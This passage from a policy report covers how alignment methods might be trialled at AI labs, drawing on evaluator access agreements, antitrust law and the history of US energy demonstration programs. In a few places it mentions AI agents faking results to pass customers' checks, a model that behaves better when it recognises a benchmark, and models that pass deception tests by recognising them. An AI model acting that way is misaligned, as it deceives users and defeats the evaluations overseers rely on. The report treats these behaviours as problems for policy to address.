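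OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and with Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. OpenAI can ask these organisations to delay publication and remove confidential information. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show that the terms vary even within the program.

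| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Agreed areas, for six people over four months | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks |
| What the company can keep out of print | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
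| What the evaluator can say about it | Whether there were redactions, and whether its findings depended on them | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo faces another restriction. In an explanation quoted by Mowshowitz, it says it can publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about redactions to it. This is more than Anthropic offered the British committee, but OpenAI's committee is still part of its own system of oversight.

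In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that OpenAI had promised employee-like access in September but delivered much narrower access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

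A demonstration program could borrow Apollo's rule that bad news is not a reason for redaction, and METR's list of missing evidence. It should avoid Transluce's restriction on internal-only models, because a trial often has to use a model that the lab has not released, and the results might then never be published. A better rule would set a publication date whether or not the lab releases the model.

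### When an evaluator's word is enough

An evaluator who has seen everything can tell other labs that a method worked, but those labs may still be unable to make it work themselves. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that because the available tests are so unreliable, safety standards cannot develop if people have to trust opaque judgements. The same problem would arise if an evaluator endorsed an alignment method without publishing the evidence.

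Outside evaluators could still try the same method at two labs without showing either lab the other's code, which publication can't do. In early 2026 METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from exceptions noted there, none of the companies had redacted anything that mattered to the report's conclusions. An outside team with similar access to two labs could test a method at both and publish the results.

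The team would have to keep each lab's secrets from the other. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such precautions limit how much the team can explain when a method works at one lab and fails at the other.

### Antitrust law and cooperation between labs

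Labs could also exchange methods directly. OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic said such testing works better when organisations share what they learn, because no single team can think of every useful test. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and the labs' lawyers may advise against cooperation even when it would probably be legal.

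The antitrust risk depends on what the labs agree to do. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) identifies four concerns: limiting output, fixing prices, dividing up the market and sharing competitively sensitive information. Two labs that exchange a training method do not reduce the supply of AI models. If they also agreed to hold back their next models until both had adopted the method, they would come much closer to limiting output. Release dates, prices and plans for future training runs are competitively sensitive, and sharing them through an evaluator would not make the exchange safe.

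The legal risk became less theoretical on September 18, 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

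The suit concerns the pace of development, so it does not directly challenge the sharing of alignment methods. Publishing a method openly also looks safer than exchanging it privately, because it gives the participants no advantage over smaller competitors. But the subscribers are relying on public statements, so openness alone is not a defence. A lab could reasonably publish technical results and leave out any suggestions about when rivals should release their models.

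Most antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Regulators could use guidance to specify which exchanges are acceptable without protecting agreements that restrict competition under the pretext of safety. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024. The regulators' previous joint guidelines, which recognised that consumers can benefit when competitors collaborate, stopped applying that year.

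Guidance indicates what regulators are likely to do, but it does not stop customers from suing, which is a serious weakness. Felstead therefore also considers legislation modelled on existing joint research laws. One possible model is the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which requires courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and lets companies that notify regulators avoid the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim. A similar law for alignment trials would reduce the labs' legal risk while leaving them liable for agreements that went beyond the research.

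## Why some demonstrated technologies were adopted and others were not

A technology can work in a demonstration and still not be adopted, because nobody has a reason to buy it. American power companies fitted cleaner burners to their coal plants after the law required them to cut pollution. Few tried to capture carbon dioxide, because no law required them to cut it. Alignment methods that improve a lab's products already have something like a market, but methods against rare and serious failures mostly do not, and the AI laws in force in late 2026 do little to create one.

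### RAND's 24 demonstrations

In a 1976 study for RAND, Baer and colleagues examined 24 federal projects meant to bring new technologies into commercial use. Only some of the projects concerned energy. The cases they wrote up include two New England nuclear reactors, a nuclear-powered ship, a fish protein factory, a hydraulic artificial knee and a mechanised garbage truck.

The successful projects tended to use technology that already worked. Someone outside the federal government had usually proposed them and shared the cost and risk. An industry was ready to make and sell the product, its intended users helped plan the project, and there was no tight deadline. The study concluded that technologies spread through "market pull" rather than "technology push", and that demonstrations were a weak way to overcome institutional obstacles.

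The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Role of Demonstrations in Federal R&D Policy* (1978), which RAND researchers wrote for Congress, reports that no project with a strict deadline led to wider use. Projects also rarely led to wider use if the federal government paid more than 90 percent of the cost, or if they began with basic technical problems unsolved.

Engineers at Freeport, Texas, demonstrated a desalination process while they were still developing it. They improved it a good deal but had to keep stopping the plant. Potential buyers took the stoppages as a sign that the process was unreliable, and nobody adopted it. An alignment program could make the same mistake by demonstrating a method such as gradient routing to other labs before its developers have stopped it from damaging a model's coding ability.

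Godzilla failed for a different reason. City staff in Scottsdale, Arizona, designed this garbage truck to need a smaller crew. The city paid nearly 40 percent of the cost, and more than 90 percent of the public approved. But no company that equips garbage trucks had taken part, and the city could not find one to sell the design, so it spread only piecemeal. An outside team's alignment method could also see only piecemeal adoption if no engineer at the lab is responsible for it when the trial ends.

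Twenty-four projects is a small sample, and the traits of the successful ones tend to occur together. A technology that companies want will attract private money, private initiative and willing manufacturers, so the money may be a sign of demand rather than a cause of success. The main conclusion is also somewhat circular, since a technology counts as a success if people adopt it. The more useful advice is to look for demand before spending. Officials can ask possible participants how much they would pay, and treat a refusal as evidence of weak demand.

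Companies can pay most of the cost of developing a technology and still not adopt it. The National Research Council's 2001 *Evaluation of the Fossil Energy Programs* lists what companies and the Department of Energy each spent. Companies paid only 8 percent of the cost of magnetohydrodynamics, which generates electricity by passing hot gas through a magnetic field, and the department spent over $1 billion on it without any commercial result. Companies paid 87 percent of the cost of oil shale, mostly on their own projects, but it failed too because the oil companies wanted it only as long as they expected oil to stay expensive.

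### Burners that the law required

Burning coal produces nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and acid rain. A low-NOx burner produces less NOx by limiting the air in the hottest part of the flame and adding the rest later, where the temperature is lower.

The Clean Coal program tested low-NOx burners at four power stations, each with a different type of boiler. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reducing Emissions of Nitrogen Oxides via Low-NOX Burner Technologies* (1996) reports that they cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 37 to 69 percent at full load. For three of the four boiler types, the equipment cost less than $10 per kilowatt of capacity, or under $5 million for a 500-megawatt plant. The alternative was to treat the exhaust gas with a catalyst, which cost at least $50 per kilowatt.

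The burners were cheap, but they earned power companies no money. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act gave companies a reason to buy them. Starting in 1996, the Environmental Protection Agency limited emissions from 169 boilers of the two most common types, and another 580 had to comply by 2000. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Clean Coal Technology Demonstration Program* (2012), 75 percent of American coal plants have since installed low-NOx burners.

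The department claims in the same document that 75 percent of coal plants use technology "with roots in" its program, but the National Research Council gave it much less credit. By 2001 companies had installed low-NOx burners on about 200,000 megawatts of coal plants, but the department had contributed little to most of that technology. It played a larger part in demonstrating advanced exhaust treatment, which by then covered only about 5,000 megawatts, with another 40,000 on order. The reviewers thought the demonstrations had probably made the improved controls commercially viable several years sooner.

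The Department of Energy and the National Research Council disagreed about the economic benefits of the department's work on nitrogen oxides (NOx). The department estimated them at $17.1 billion through 2005, according to the Council's case study. It compared new catalytic systems, which removed a ton of NOx for $1,600, with those available before the federal program, which cost $3,000 a ton. This comparison does not account for improvements that others would have made without the program, although much of the development came from Europe and Japan. The Council counted no economic benefit, partly because regulation was driving the purchases.

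It did count cleaner air as a benefit, crediting the technology with avoiding 25 million tons of nitrogen oxides and valuing the damage at $2,300 a tonne, for a total of more than $50 billion. But the law would have forced companies to make many of these cuts with other equipment, so the program should get credit only for cuts that came earlier or went further because of it. For example, if it brought forward cuts of a million tons a year by three years, it would account for 3 million tons.

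The same program and the same law had a different result for sulphur dioxide. The department helped pay for advanced scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gas, and they worked. But the law let companies switch to coal with less sulphur or buy emission allowances from each other. Both were usually cheaper, so few companies had installed the advanced scrubbers by 2001. A limit on pollution creates demand for the cheapest way to meet it, which may not be the one the government has demonstrated. This is a good outcome if the cheaper method works as well. If an AI law let labs choose how to show that a model is safe, they would also look for the cheapest way, and a regulator would find it much harder to tell whether that way worked than it is with sulphur dioxide.

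### How the verdict changed with time

By March 1994, companies had made only two commercial sales of technology from the Clean Coal program, and GAO thought it was too soon to tell whether the program had succeeded. By the end of 1999, 15 of the 24 completed projects had led to sales, according to GAO's *Clean Coal Technology* (2000). The other nine had cost the Department of Energy $119 million, out of about $400 million for all 24. In 2012 the department counted more than 20 commercially successful technologies.

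The standard for inclusion in these counts is low. One of the sales was a $1.3 million system that the US Army bought to dispose of hazardous waste, which is very different from routine use at power stations. The department also supplied the sales data.

Sources differ on the number of projects in the program because they count different things. GAO (1994) counted 46 active or completed projects, while Godley and Joseph counted 45 the same year. In 2000 GAO started from all 50 projects that had ever received an award, including those that had since withdrawn. The department's 2012 figure of 33 covers only projects that finished successfully. Congress appropriated about $2.75 billion for the program, but the 2012 account, limited to those 33 projects, gives a federal share of $1.3 billion and a private share of $1.95 billion.

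Funders could judge adoption sooner in an alignment program than in an energy program, because AI labs replace their models often. But a lab's decision to use a method on one model right after a subsidised trial would be very weak evidence of lasting adoption. A better test would be whether the lab still used the method two or three models later, and whether a second lab had adopted it.

### Carbon capture without a carbon price

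Carbon capture had no law like the 1990 one to support it. When companies applied for federal money in 2009, they expected Congress to put a price on carbon dioxide. The House passed a bill that year, but the Senate never voted on it. American Electric Power had planned to capture at least 90 percent of the carbon dioxide in part of the exhaust from a West Virginia power station. The company withdrew after the definition phase because it had no emissions law to comply with and no assurance that it could recover the cost. Basin Electric, in North Dakota, could not find a workable business plan even with a possible $100 million from the government.

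GAO found that competition from cheap natural gas added to the plants' problems. The department could have managed its awards much better, but that would not have given the plants a customer for their carbon dioxide.

Petra Nova had a customer for its captured carbon dioxide. An 80-mile pipeline took the gas to a Texas oil field, where the operators pumped it underground to force out more oil. The capture plant entered commercial operation in late 2016 and stopped in May 2020, when oil prices were too low to make this worthwhile. JX Nippon, a Japanese oil company that owned half of the plant, bought the other half in 2022 and restarted the plant in September 2023. By then oil prices had recovered and Congress had increased the tax credit for captured carbon dioxide. The equipment was much the same in all three periods, so the plant's use mostly followed the price of oil and the size of the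 tax credit.

### Synthetic fuels and the price of oil

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation made an even larger bet on the oil price. Congress created it in 1980, after the second oil shock in six years, to produce fuel from coal and shale. The law set a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987, according to energy economist Hans Landsberg's *The Death of Synfuels* in Resources. Meeting that target would have taken ten plants producing 50,000 barrels a day each, and nobody had built one that size. The ten plants would have cost $35 billion to $45 billion, about twice what Congress made available at first.

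Oil prices began to fall in 1982, and most of the companies withdrew. President Reagan signed the law abolishing the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in December 1985. Landsberg thought Congress should have made learning the goal, because a production target only makes sense if people will want the product. Similarly, a target for the number of labs using a given alignment method would only make sense if labs will want to use it.

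The type of support affected how much the government lost. The government guaranteed a price for fuel from several plants, and owed nothing unless they produced some. One of these, a shale plant in Colorado with a $400 million guarantee, had technical faults that kept it from performing. At the Great Plains gas plant in North Dakota, the Energy Department instead guaranteed a $1.5 billion loan. The plant worked, but its owners abandoned it when it could not make money. The department had to run the plant itself and had not found a buyer by January 1986. An alignment program could copy the price guarantee by paying a lab for each new model once evaluators confirm that the lab has used the method on it.

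### What would keep a lab using a method

After a trial, the lab has to pay for the method again with every new model. Suppose the method costs $3 million per model and brings in $1 million from customers. The lab will drop the method when the subsidy ends unless it gains at least $2 million per model in some other way.

Customers provide the most dependable demand for alignment methods. A business that uses an AI agent to write software will probably notice if the agent fakes its results, and it can switch to another lab. This rewards labs for adopting methods that reduce cheating on ordinary tasks, but not methods that prevent failures customers rarely see. Customers may even prefer an agent that cheats well enough to pass their own checks.

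The other possible sources of demand are mostly legal. None of them requires a lab to use a named alignment method.

| Source of demand | Position in late 2026 | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | US courts apply ordinary negligence and product law; a new EU directive covers software sold after December 9, 2026 | Less harm of the kinds that courts compensate |
| Insurance | Labs have no general duty to insure against harm from their models; since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI | Very little so far |
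| US government purchasing | A 2025 executive order tells agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral | Certain kinds of answers |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Lower risk in principle, but largely tests and documents |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign this voluntary code write a safety framework and a report on each model, covering loss of control among other risks | Documents, plus safeguards that the company selects and must justify |
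| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents | Keeping published promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with duties similar to California's | Keeping published promises |

These laws mainly produce paperwork, but the paperwork can be partly binding. Under SB 53, a lab that promises in its framework to use a method breaks the law if it stops without saying so. A demonstration program could require a lab to add the method to its framework after a successful trial. The protection would be modest, because the lab could still change its framework. But it would have to publish the new version and its reasons.

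The EU AI Act may do more to spread methods of checking models than methods of training them. It requires developers to evaluate their models with tools that reflect the "state of the art". If a demonstration showed that an interpretability audit catches failures that ordinary tests miss, regulators could argue that the state of the art now includes such audits and that other labs should use them. The Act gives regulators no equally direct way to push for a training method such as gradient routing, because a developer can argue that it has reduced the risk in some other way.

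Liability could give AI labs a reason to adopt alignment methods that have been demonstrated. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, a court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Most other tug owners did not supply radios either, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. After a successful demonstration, people suing an AI lab could similarly argue that the lab chose not to use a method that had worked on a production model.

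How much this is worth to a lab depends on how much of the harm the lab expects to pay for. Suppose the method in the earlier example halves the chance that a model causes $1 billion of damage, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, preventing $5 million of expected harm. If the lab would have to pay for all of the damage, the method is worth more to it than the $3 million cost. If it expects to pay for only a fifth, the method saves it $1 million in damages. Adding the $1 million from customers brings the benefit to only $2 million, so the lab drops the method. To keep it, the lab must expect to pay for at least 40 percent of the damage. That is unlikely for the worst accidents, because the damage could exceed everything the lab owns.

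In the 1950s, utilities could not get liability insurance for nuclear reactors. The Office of Technology Assessment cited this as a barrier that more demonstrations could not have removed, since the utilities did not lack information. The Price-Anderson Act removed the barrier by limiting liability. A similar cap for AI would make it easier for labs to buy insurance, but it would also weaken their financial incentive to prevent a disaster. A government offering such a cap could ask labs to use demonstrated safety methods in return.

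Insurers could in theory charge less to labs that use better alignment methods. To set the discount, they would need to know how much a method reduces losses, and there have been too few large AI accidents to tell. Demonstration results could help a little, but insurers, like everyone else, would have trouble working out whether good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour in use.

### Whether a strong rule would be enough

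If demand matters this much, a government might do better to pass a strict law instead of funding demonstrations. The burners partly support this idea, because most came from manufacturers who needed little federal help once the law had created a market. Cars are a better example. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut several exhaust pollutants by about 90 percent within roughly five years, although no car on sale could meet the limits. The companies won some delays, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975.

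Regulators are often more cautious than Congress was in 1970. EPA set different NOx limits for different types of boiler, and a company could get a looser limit if it showed that its boiler could not meet the standard one with low-NOx burners. The limits that took effect in 1996 did not cover two of the four boiler types in the Clean Coal tests. By September of that year, EPA had proposed limits for both, as well as tighter limits for the common types, arguing that better technology was now available. The U.S. Department of Energy reports that it and several project teams gave EPA data to confirm its targets. The demonstrations probably helped EPA decide how strict to make this second round of limits, though the 1990 law had already provided for it.

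Alignment differs from both examples because nobody can measure it directly. An inspector can measure the nitrogen oxides in a chimney, so the law can set a limit and let the company decide how to meet it. If a law required models to pass a test for deception, labs could, perhaps unintentionally, train models that pass by recognising the test. Fable 5.2 already behaves better when a prompt identifies a task as part of a benchmark. Until the tests improve, a regulator would have to require particular methods or checks, and would need evidence that they work on production models. This makes the case for demonstrating before regulating stronger for alignment than it was for burners.

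Some past demonstrations were meant mainly to inform a regulator. In the Refan project, NASA worked with manufacturers and airlines to test quieter jet engines, and the results helped the Federal Aviation Administration shape its noise policy. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that such results are less useful if the opposing sides do not agree in advance on what to measure. It also found that politicians act after a crisis whether or not anyone has results ready. An alignment program would benefit from agreeing on its tests with regulators, labs and the labs' critics before the first trial, and from having some results before the next serious accident.

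Evidence can also persuade a regulator not to impose a stricter rule. Research by the department and the power industry helped EPA conclude in 1993 that it did not need to treat coal ash as hazardous waste. The National Research Council estimated the savings at about $3 billion. Some labs might similarly join an alignment trial hoping to show, for instance, that a cheap check works as well as an expensive one that lawmakers are considering.

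The National Research Council recommended that the department consider pairing demonstrations of technologies for near-term use with incentives for buyers. For an alignment method that customers will not pay for, a government could announce before the trial that it will require the method if it passes agreed tests at an acceptable cost. Labs would then know that a successful trial would lead to routine use. But a lab that did not want the requirement would have a reason to want the trial to fail, and it could easily make failure more likely by assigning a weak team or supplying an unsuitable model. An outside team would therefore have to run the trial, under a contract that set out the lab's obligations.

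## Who runs the program, and whether it survives a change of government

A government can promise to require an alignment method that passes a trial, but its successor can cancel the trial. Politics has damaged American energy demonstrations both by prolonging them and by disrupting them. Congress kept paying for the Clinch River reactor for years after a president tried to end it. In 2025, the office managing about 100 newer projects lost most of its staff within five months of a change of president. An alignment program would probably be more exposed to sudden cancellation, because it would create few jobs in any politician's district.

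### Why bad projects survive

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) studies six federal attempts to commercialise a technology: the supersonic airliner, satellites, the space shuttle, Clinch River, synthetic fuels and solar cells. Deutch (2011), in *An Energy Technology Corporation Will Improve the Federal Government's Efforts to Accelerate*, quotes Cohen and Noll's conclusion that political forces had kept the country from ever running an effective program of this kind.

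Elections are one reason governments tend to build demonstration plants too early and too large. A politician who faces voters every few years gains more from a plant under construction than from research that may pay off in twenty years. The contractors and workers at a large plant also know exactly what they would lose if it closed, while each taxpayer would save only a few dollars. *Publicly funded demonstrations* (Nemet 2023) quotes one book's prediction that such projects will be prone to "performance underruns and cost overruns".

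A state's senators can have a good reason to vote for a project that the country should stop. Suppose a reactor would cost $2.2 billion to finish and be worth only $1 billion to the country. If one state would receive a third of the spending, about $730 million, and a fifth of that would be a real gain to people who would otherwise have earned less, the state gains almost $150 million. If its residents pay 2 percent of federal taxes, they contribute only $44 million. Its senators can also trade votes with senators who want something built elsewhere.

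At the end of 1980, when about $1 billion had already been spent on Clinch River, GAO estimated that finishing it would cost $2.2 billion. The project had political motives from the start. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Rise and Demise*, President Nixon saw it more as a way to win votes with government-funded jobs than as a commercial proposition. The Atomic Energy Commission was running out of projects large enough for its budget.

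President Carter tried to end the Clinch River Breeder Reactor project in 1977. GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979) lists the administration's reasons: breeder reactors could help nuclear weapons spread, the country needed them less than planners had expected, and this one was obsolete, small and expensive. Congress kept funding it. Howard Baker, a senator from Tennessee, became majority leader in 1981 and saved the project in a close vote in 1982. In October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against further funding.

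The Clinch River breeder reactor project lasted partly because of local jobs, but also because some of its supporters expected a shortage of uranium. In 1981, GAO advised Congress to build a breeder if it wanted nuclear power for the long term, though not necessarily the one at Clinch River. Projects with fewer defenders fared worse. For example, the Reagan administration cut solar research sharply in the early 1980s while Clinch River was still receiving money.

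An alignment trial is more like solar research in this respect. It needs computing and perhaps a dozen engineers, many of them in San Francisco or London. No senator's state would lose a thousand jobs if the trial ended, though it might gain other defenders, such as research groups that depend on its grants or a lab that likes to advertise its participation.

### What happened to the projects of 2009

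The 2009 economic stimulus made it possible to test whether Cohen and Noll's argument still held. Hart (2018), in *Beyond the Technology Pork Barrel*, assessed 53 demonstration projects that the Obama administration began between 2009 and 2011. The five criteria, taken from earlier research, were how the Energy Department chose and ended projects, how it shared costs, who its partners were, how it shared information, and whether conditions favoured investment in later plants. If the political pressures were as strong as before, failing projects should have continued.

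Hart found that the department ended weak projects more readily than a reader of the older book would expect. American Electric Power gave up its carbon capture project in West Virginia in 2011. Pacific Gas and Electric won a stimulus grant to store compressed air in a depleted gas reservoir, decided the idea was not feasible, and never built the plant. FutureGen, the Illinois carbon capture plant and by far the largest of the 53 projects, ended in early 2015.

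These cases are weaker evidence against Cohen and Noll than they seem. In West Virginia and California the company withdrew, and a local politician can do little about that. FutureGen, where politicians were heavily involved, fits Cohen and Noll's theory fairly well. Martin (2015), in *As the Feds pull out, dreams of "clean coal" fade*, called the project "exceedingly hard to kill". The Bush administration launched it in 2003 and withdrew in 2008 as the estimated cost rose. President Obama, a former senator from Illinois, revived it the next year, as he had pledged during his campaign.

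The expiry of the stimulus money in September 2015 helped to end FutureGen. Defenders of a project with an ordinary annual budget have to win it a place in the next year's spending bill, as Clinch River's did repeatedly. FutureGen's defenders needed Congress to extend the deadline, and it declined. The Congressional Research Service's *Recovery Act Funding for DOE Carbon Capture and Sequestration (CCS) Projects* reports that about $1.4 billion of the $3.4 billion for carbon capture was still unspent when the deadline passed, including $795 million for FutureGen.

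The deadline also did harm by hurrying the department's choices in 2009, and officials overrode their own spending limits on several coal projects before it arrived. Permits and lawsuits were part of what held up FutureGen, and a sound project with the same delays would have lost its money too. An alignment trial that takes months is less likely to lose its funding this way. A two-year limit would give a sound trial time to recover from a bad start and force the sponsors of a failing one to ask for new money in public.

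Hart warned that the conditions that made it easier to end projects "may be short-lived" and that large projects could still become pork barrels. At a discussion of the study, described in ITIF's *Crossing the "Valley of Death"* (2017), Samuel Thernstrom of the Energy Innovation Reform Project objected that Hart still underestimated how hard it is to insulate such programs from politics. Later events support Thernstrom, although the trouble came from cancelling projects rather than protecting them.

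### The Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations

The Energy Department created the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations in December 2021 to put its large projects under one expert staff. ITIF had recommended a similar office the year before, partly because it thought Congress would accept one more readily than an independent corporation. The new office wrote decision points into its awards. For any project with more than $100 million of federal money, it required an independent review of costs and management before construction. The 2021 infrastructure law provided about $21.5 billion for the office's demonstrations, with no deadline for spending it.

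None of this protected the office after President Trump returned to power in January 2025. By June its staff had fallen from 285 to 42, though the office had estimated that it needed 351, according to GAO's *Plan Needed to Meet Statutory Requirements for Clean Energy Demonstration Projects* (2026). Most of those who left, 219 people, accepted a government-wide offer to resign and keep their pay for some months. The project management division shrank from 139 people to 14, and all the independent assessors left. GAO found that the department's central project management office had agreed to take over the independent reviews if it received more money and staff, but that office had lost about 60 percent of its own staff.

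Projects that were not cancelled also suffered. Of 45 award recipients that GAO surveyed, 42 had lost their project manager. The office had approved only six of the 36 invoices GAO checked within its 30-day limit. In November 2024, one recipient submitted everything needed for a decision on its second phase. The office told it the following March to go ahead, but had not sent the amended contract by July.

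The department announced its first cancellations in May 2025, covering 24 awards worth more than $3.7 billion (Axios, *Energy Department scuttles $3.7B in clean-energy projects*, 2025). After another round in October, the office had 35 projects marked for termination, worth up to $6.4 billion, or about 35 percent of all the funding it had committed.

There may have been good reasons to end some of these projects. The department cited high costs, technical failings and its new priorities. It also noted that the previous administration had signed 16 of the first 24 awards between the election and the inauguration. But it gave GAO no analysis of how the projects had failed its standards. Resources' *If Then Terminated Projects at the US Department of Energy Need Evidence* adds that the public had too little information to tell whether the projects would have lost money. Two advanced reactor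 projects, which suited the new administration's priorities, moved to another office with their staff and continued.

The dispute remained unsettled in spring 2026. *Continued uncertainty*, from the Clean Air Task Force (CATF), an environmental group that favours many of the projects, counts nearly 650 department awards, worth about $23 billion in total, that had appeared on a published or leaked list of cancellations. Some recipients sued, arguing that the department had targeted states that vote for Democrats. A federal district court ruled that the targeted cancellations violated the Fifth Amendment of the US Constitution. In January 2026 Congress told the department to follow its published procedures before cancelling an award over a change in priorities.

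That April the department sent Congress a list of 1,951 awards that it planned to "retain/modify", without saying which it would modify. The list included 65 awards from the demonstrations office, worth about $8 billion. Five of the seven regional hydrogen projects were on it, although the president's budget that month proposed cancelling or redirecting most of their funding. The list left 364 of the threatened awards across the department unresolved. *Six Months Later*, by NRDC, another environmental group, reports that the department had made a final decision to cancel only 30 projects, worth $967 million.

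This uncertainty can deter companies even if the government eventually pays. Suppose a company must spend $20 million on the first phase of a project that will be worth $30 million to it if the government funds the later phases. If the company trusts the government, it expects to gain $10 million. If it sees a 40 percent chance that the next administration will cancel, the project's expected value falls to $18 million, less than the first phase costs, so the company stays out. GAO warned that this uncertainty might make private companies reconsider working with the federal government.

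### Making the money last

Congress normally votes money one year at a time, but it funded the Clean Coal program with advance appropriations, which approve money that becomes available in later years. This let the Department of Energy sign contracts lasting several years without returning to Congress for each instalment. ITIF reports that advance appropriations have been largely prohibited since.

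Advance appropriations protect a project from annual budget negotiations, but they would not have saved the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations. Its money was already available, and the threat came from the department that was supposed to spend it. Congress can also take back money that is not yet under contract, as it did in 2025 with the office's industrial program. That program had promised recipients about $5.1 billion and signed binding agreements for about $4.5 billion of it.

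In *When Ambition Meets Reality*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, former officials ask why so much of the money was still unspent and why it was so easy to cancel. Part of the answer is that agencies paid it out slowly. They paid out twice as much energy money in the first year of the 2009 stimulus as in the first three years of the infrastructure law. But paying quickly conflicts with staged funding.

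The standard contract made this conflict worse. At each decision point, the department could stop paying "in its sole discretion", and it could consider whether the project still served its goals. This clause was meant to stop bad projects, but it also let a new administration drop good ones. Under a better contract, a project that failed its test would get no more funding, but a government that stopped a successful project for other reasons would pay compensation. In the earlier example, a promise of $10 million in compensation would raise the project's expected value to $22 million, and the company would take part.

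The government could also hand the whole award to an independent trustee at the start. The trustee would release each instalment when the project passed its test and return the rest if it failed. The project would still be paid in stages, but a new administration would not decide whether to continue the payments. A determined Congress could still change the law.

Deutch, a chemist at MIT and former Energy Department official, proposed a much larger version of this idea, called the Energy Technology Corporation. It would receive a single appropriation of up to about $60 billion, enough for about 20 projects over ten years at up to $3 billion each. The president would nominate its eight directors and the Senate would confirm them for ten-year terms. The corporation could pay commercial salaries and would not have to follow government purchasing rules.

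Deutch modeled his proposed corporation on the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, without the production target, and credits the earlier corporation with managing projects better than the Department of Energy. But its separate budget protected it only from annual interference, and Congress abolished it once oil prices fell.

ITIF doubted that Congress would give up control of so much money. It also worried that a commercially run corporation might resist sharing what it learned or build expensive plants that the public did not want. These were reasonable objections. ITIF preferred an office inside the department, expecting that this would encourage the department to defend the work, but the office turned out to be fragile too.

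An alignment program would be far easier to fund in advance than an energy demonstration program. Fifty trials at $10 million each would cost $500 million, less than a hundredth of what Deutch wanted. Congress or Parliament could plausibly approve that much at once.

### Possible hosts for an alignment program

Five kinds of organisation could run such a program. The ratings below are judgements, and none of these organisations has yet managed a full-scale alignment trial at a frontier lab.

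| Host | Expertise | Independence from labs | Stability | Power to stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Strong in testing models, but small | Fair; it needs their cooperation | Weak | Untested |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strong in testing and alignment research | Fair; it needs their cooperation, and OpenAI adds to its grant fund | Fair | Good on paper |
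| ARIA | Depends on the program director | Good | Good until 2032 | Strong, and already used |
| Industry consortium | Best knowledge of production training | Poor | Fair; members can leave | Weak if a member objects |
| Philanthropic fund | Varies | Depends on where donors' wealth comes from | Safe from elections, exposed to share prices | Strong |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and survived the change of administration with a new name and a different emphasis. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* praises CAISI's evaluations but calls its funding precarious. In mid-2025 CAISI had $10 million a year, enough for one trial of the size used in these examples if it did nothing else.

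The FAS memo proposes an enlarged "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff whom it could hire outside the usual civil service rules. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, for a five-year total of $490 million to about $1.05 billion. Congress would authorise it for five years, preferably with a multi-year budget line, and GAO would review it after three.

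CAISI+ would have a secure computer for examining labs' models. FAS cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for this work, whereas Meta trained one of its 2024 models on 16,000. The centre could therefore test a model that a lab had trained with a new method, but could not repeat the training.

The proposed protections may not be strong enough. The Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations had money with no expiry date and still lost most of its staff. FAS would also make the centre's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks. That would give the centre influence, but a new president is likely to want a new adviser. A trial that runs across an election would therefore be safer in a less political organisation.

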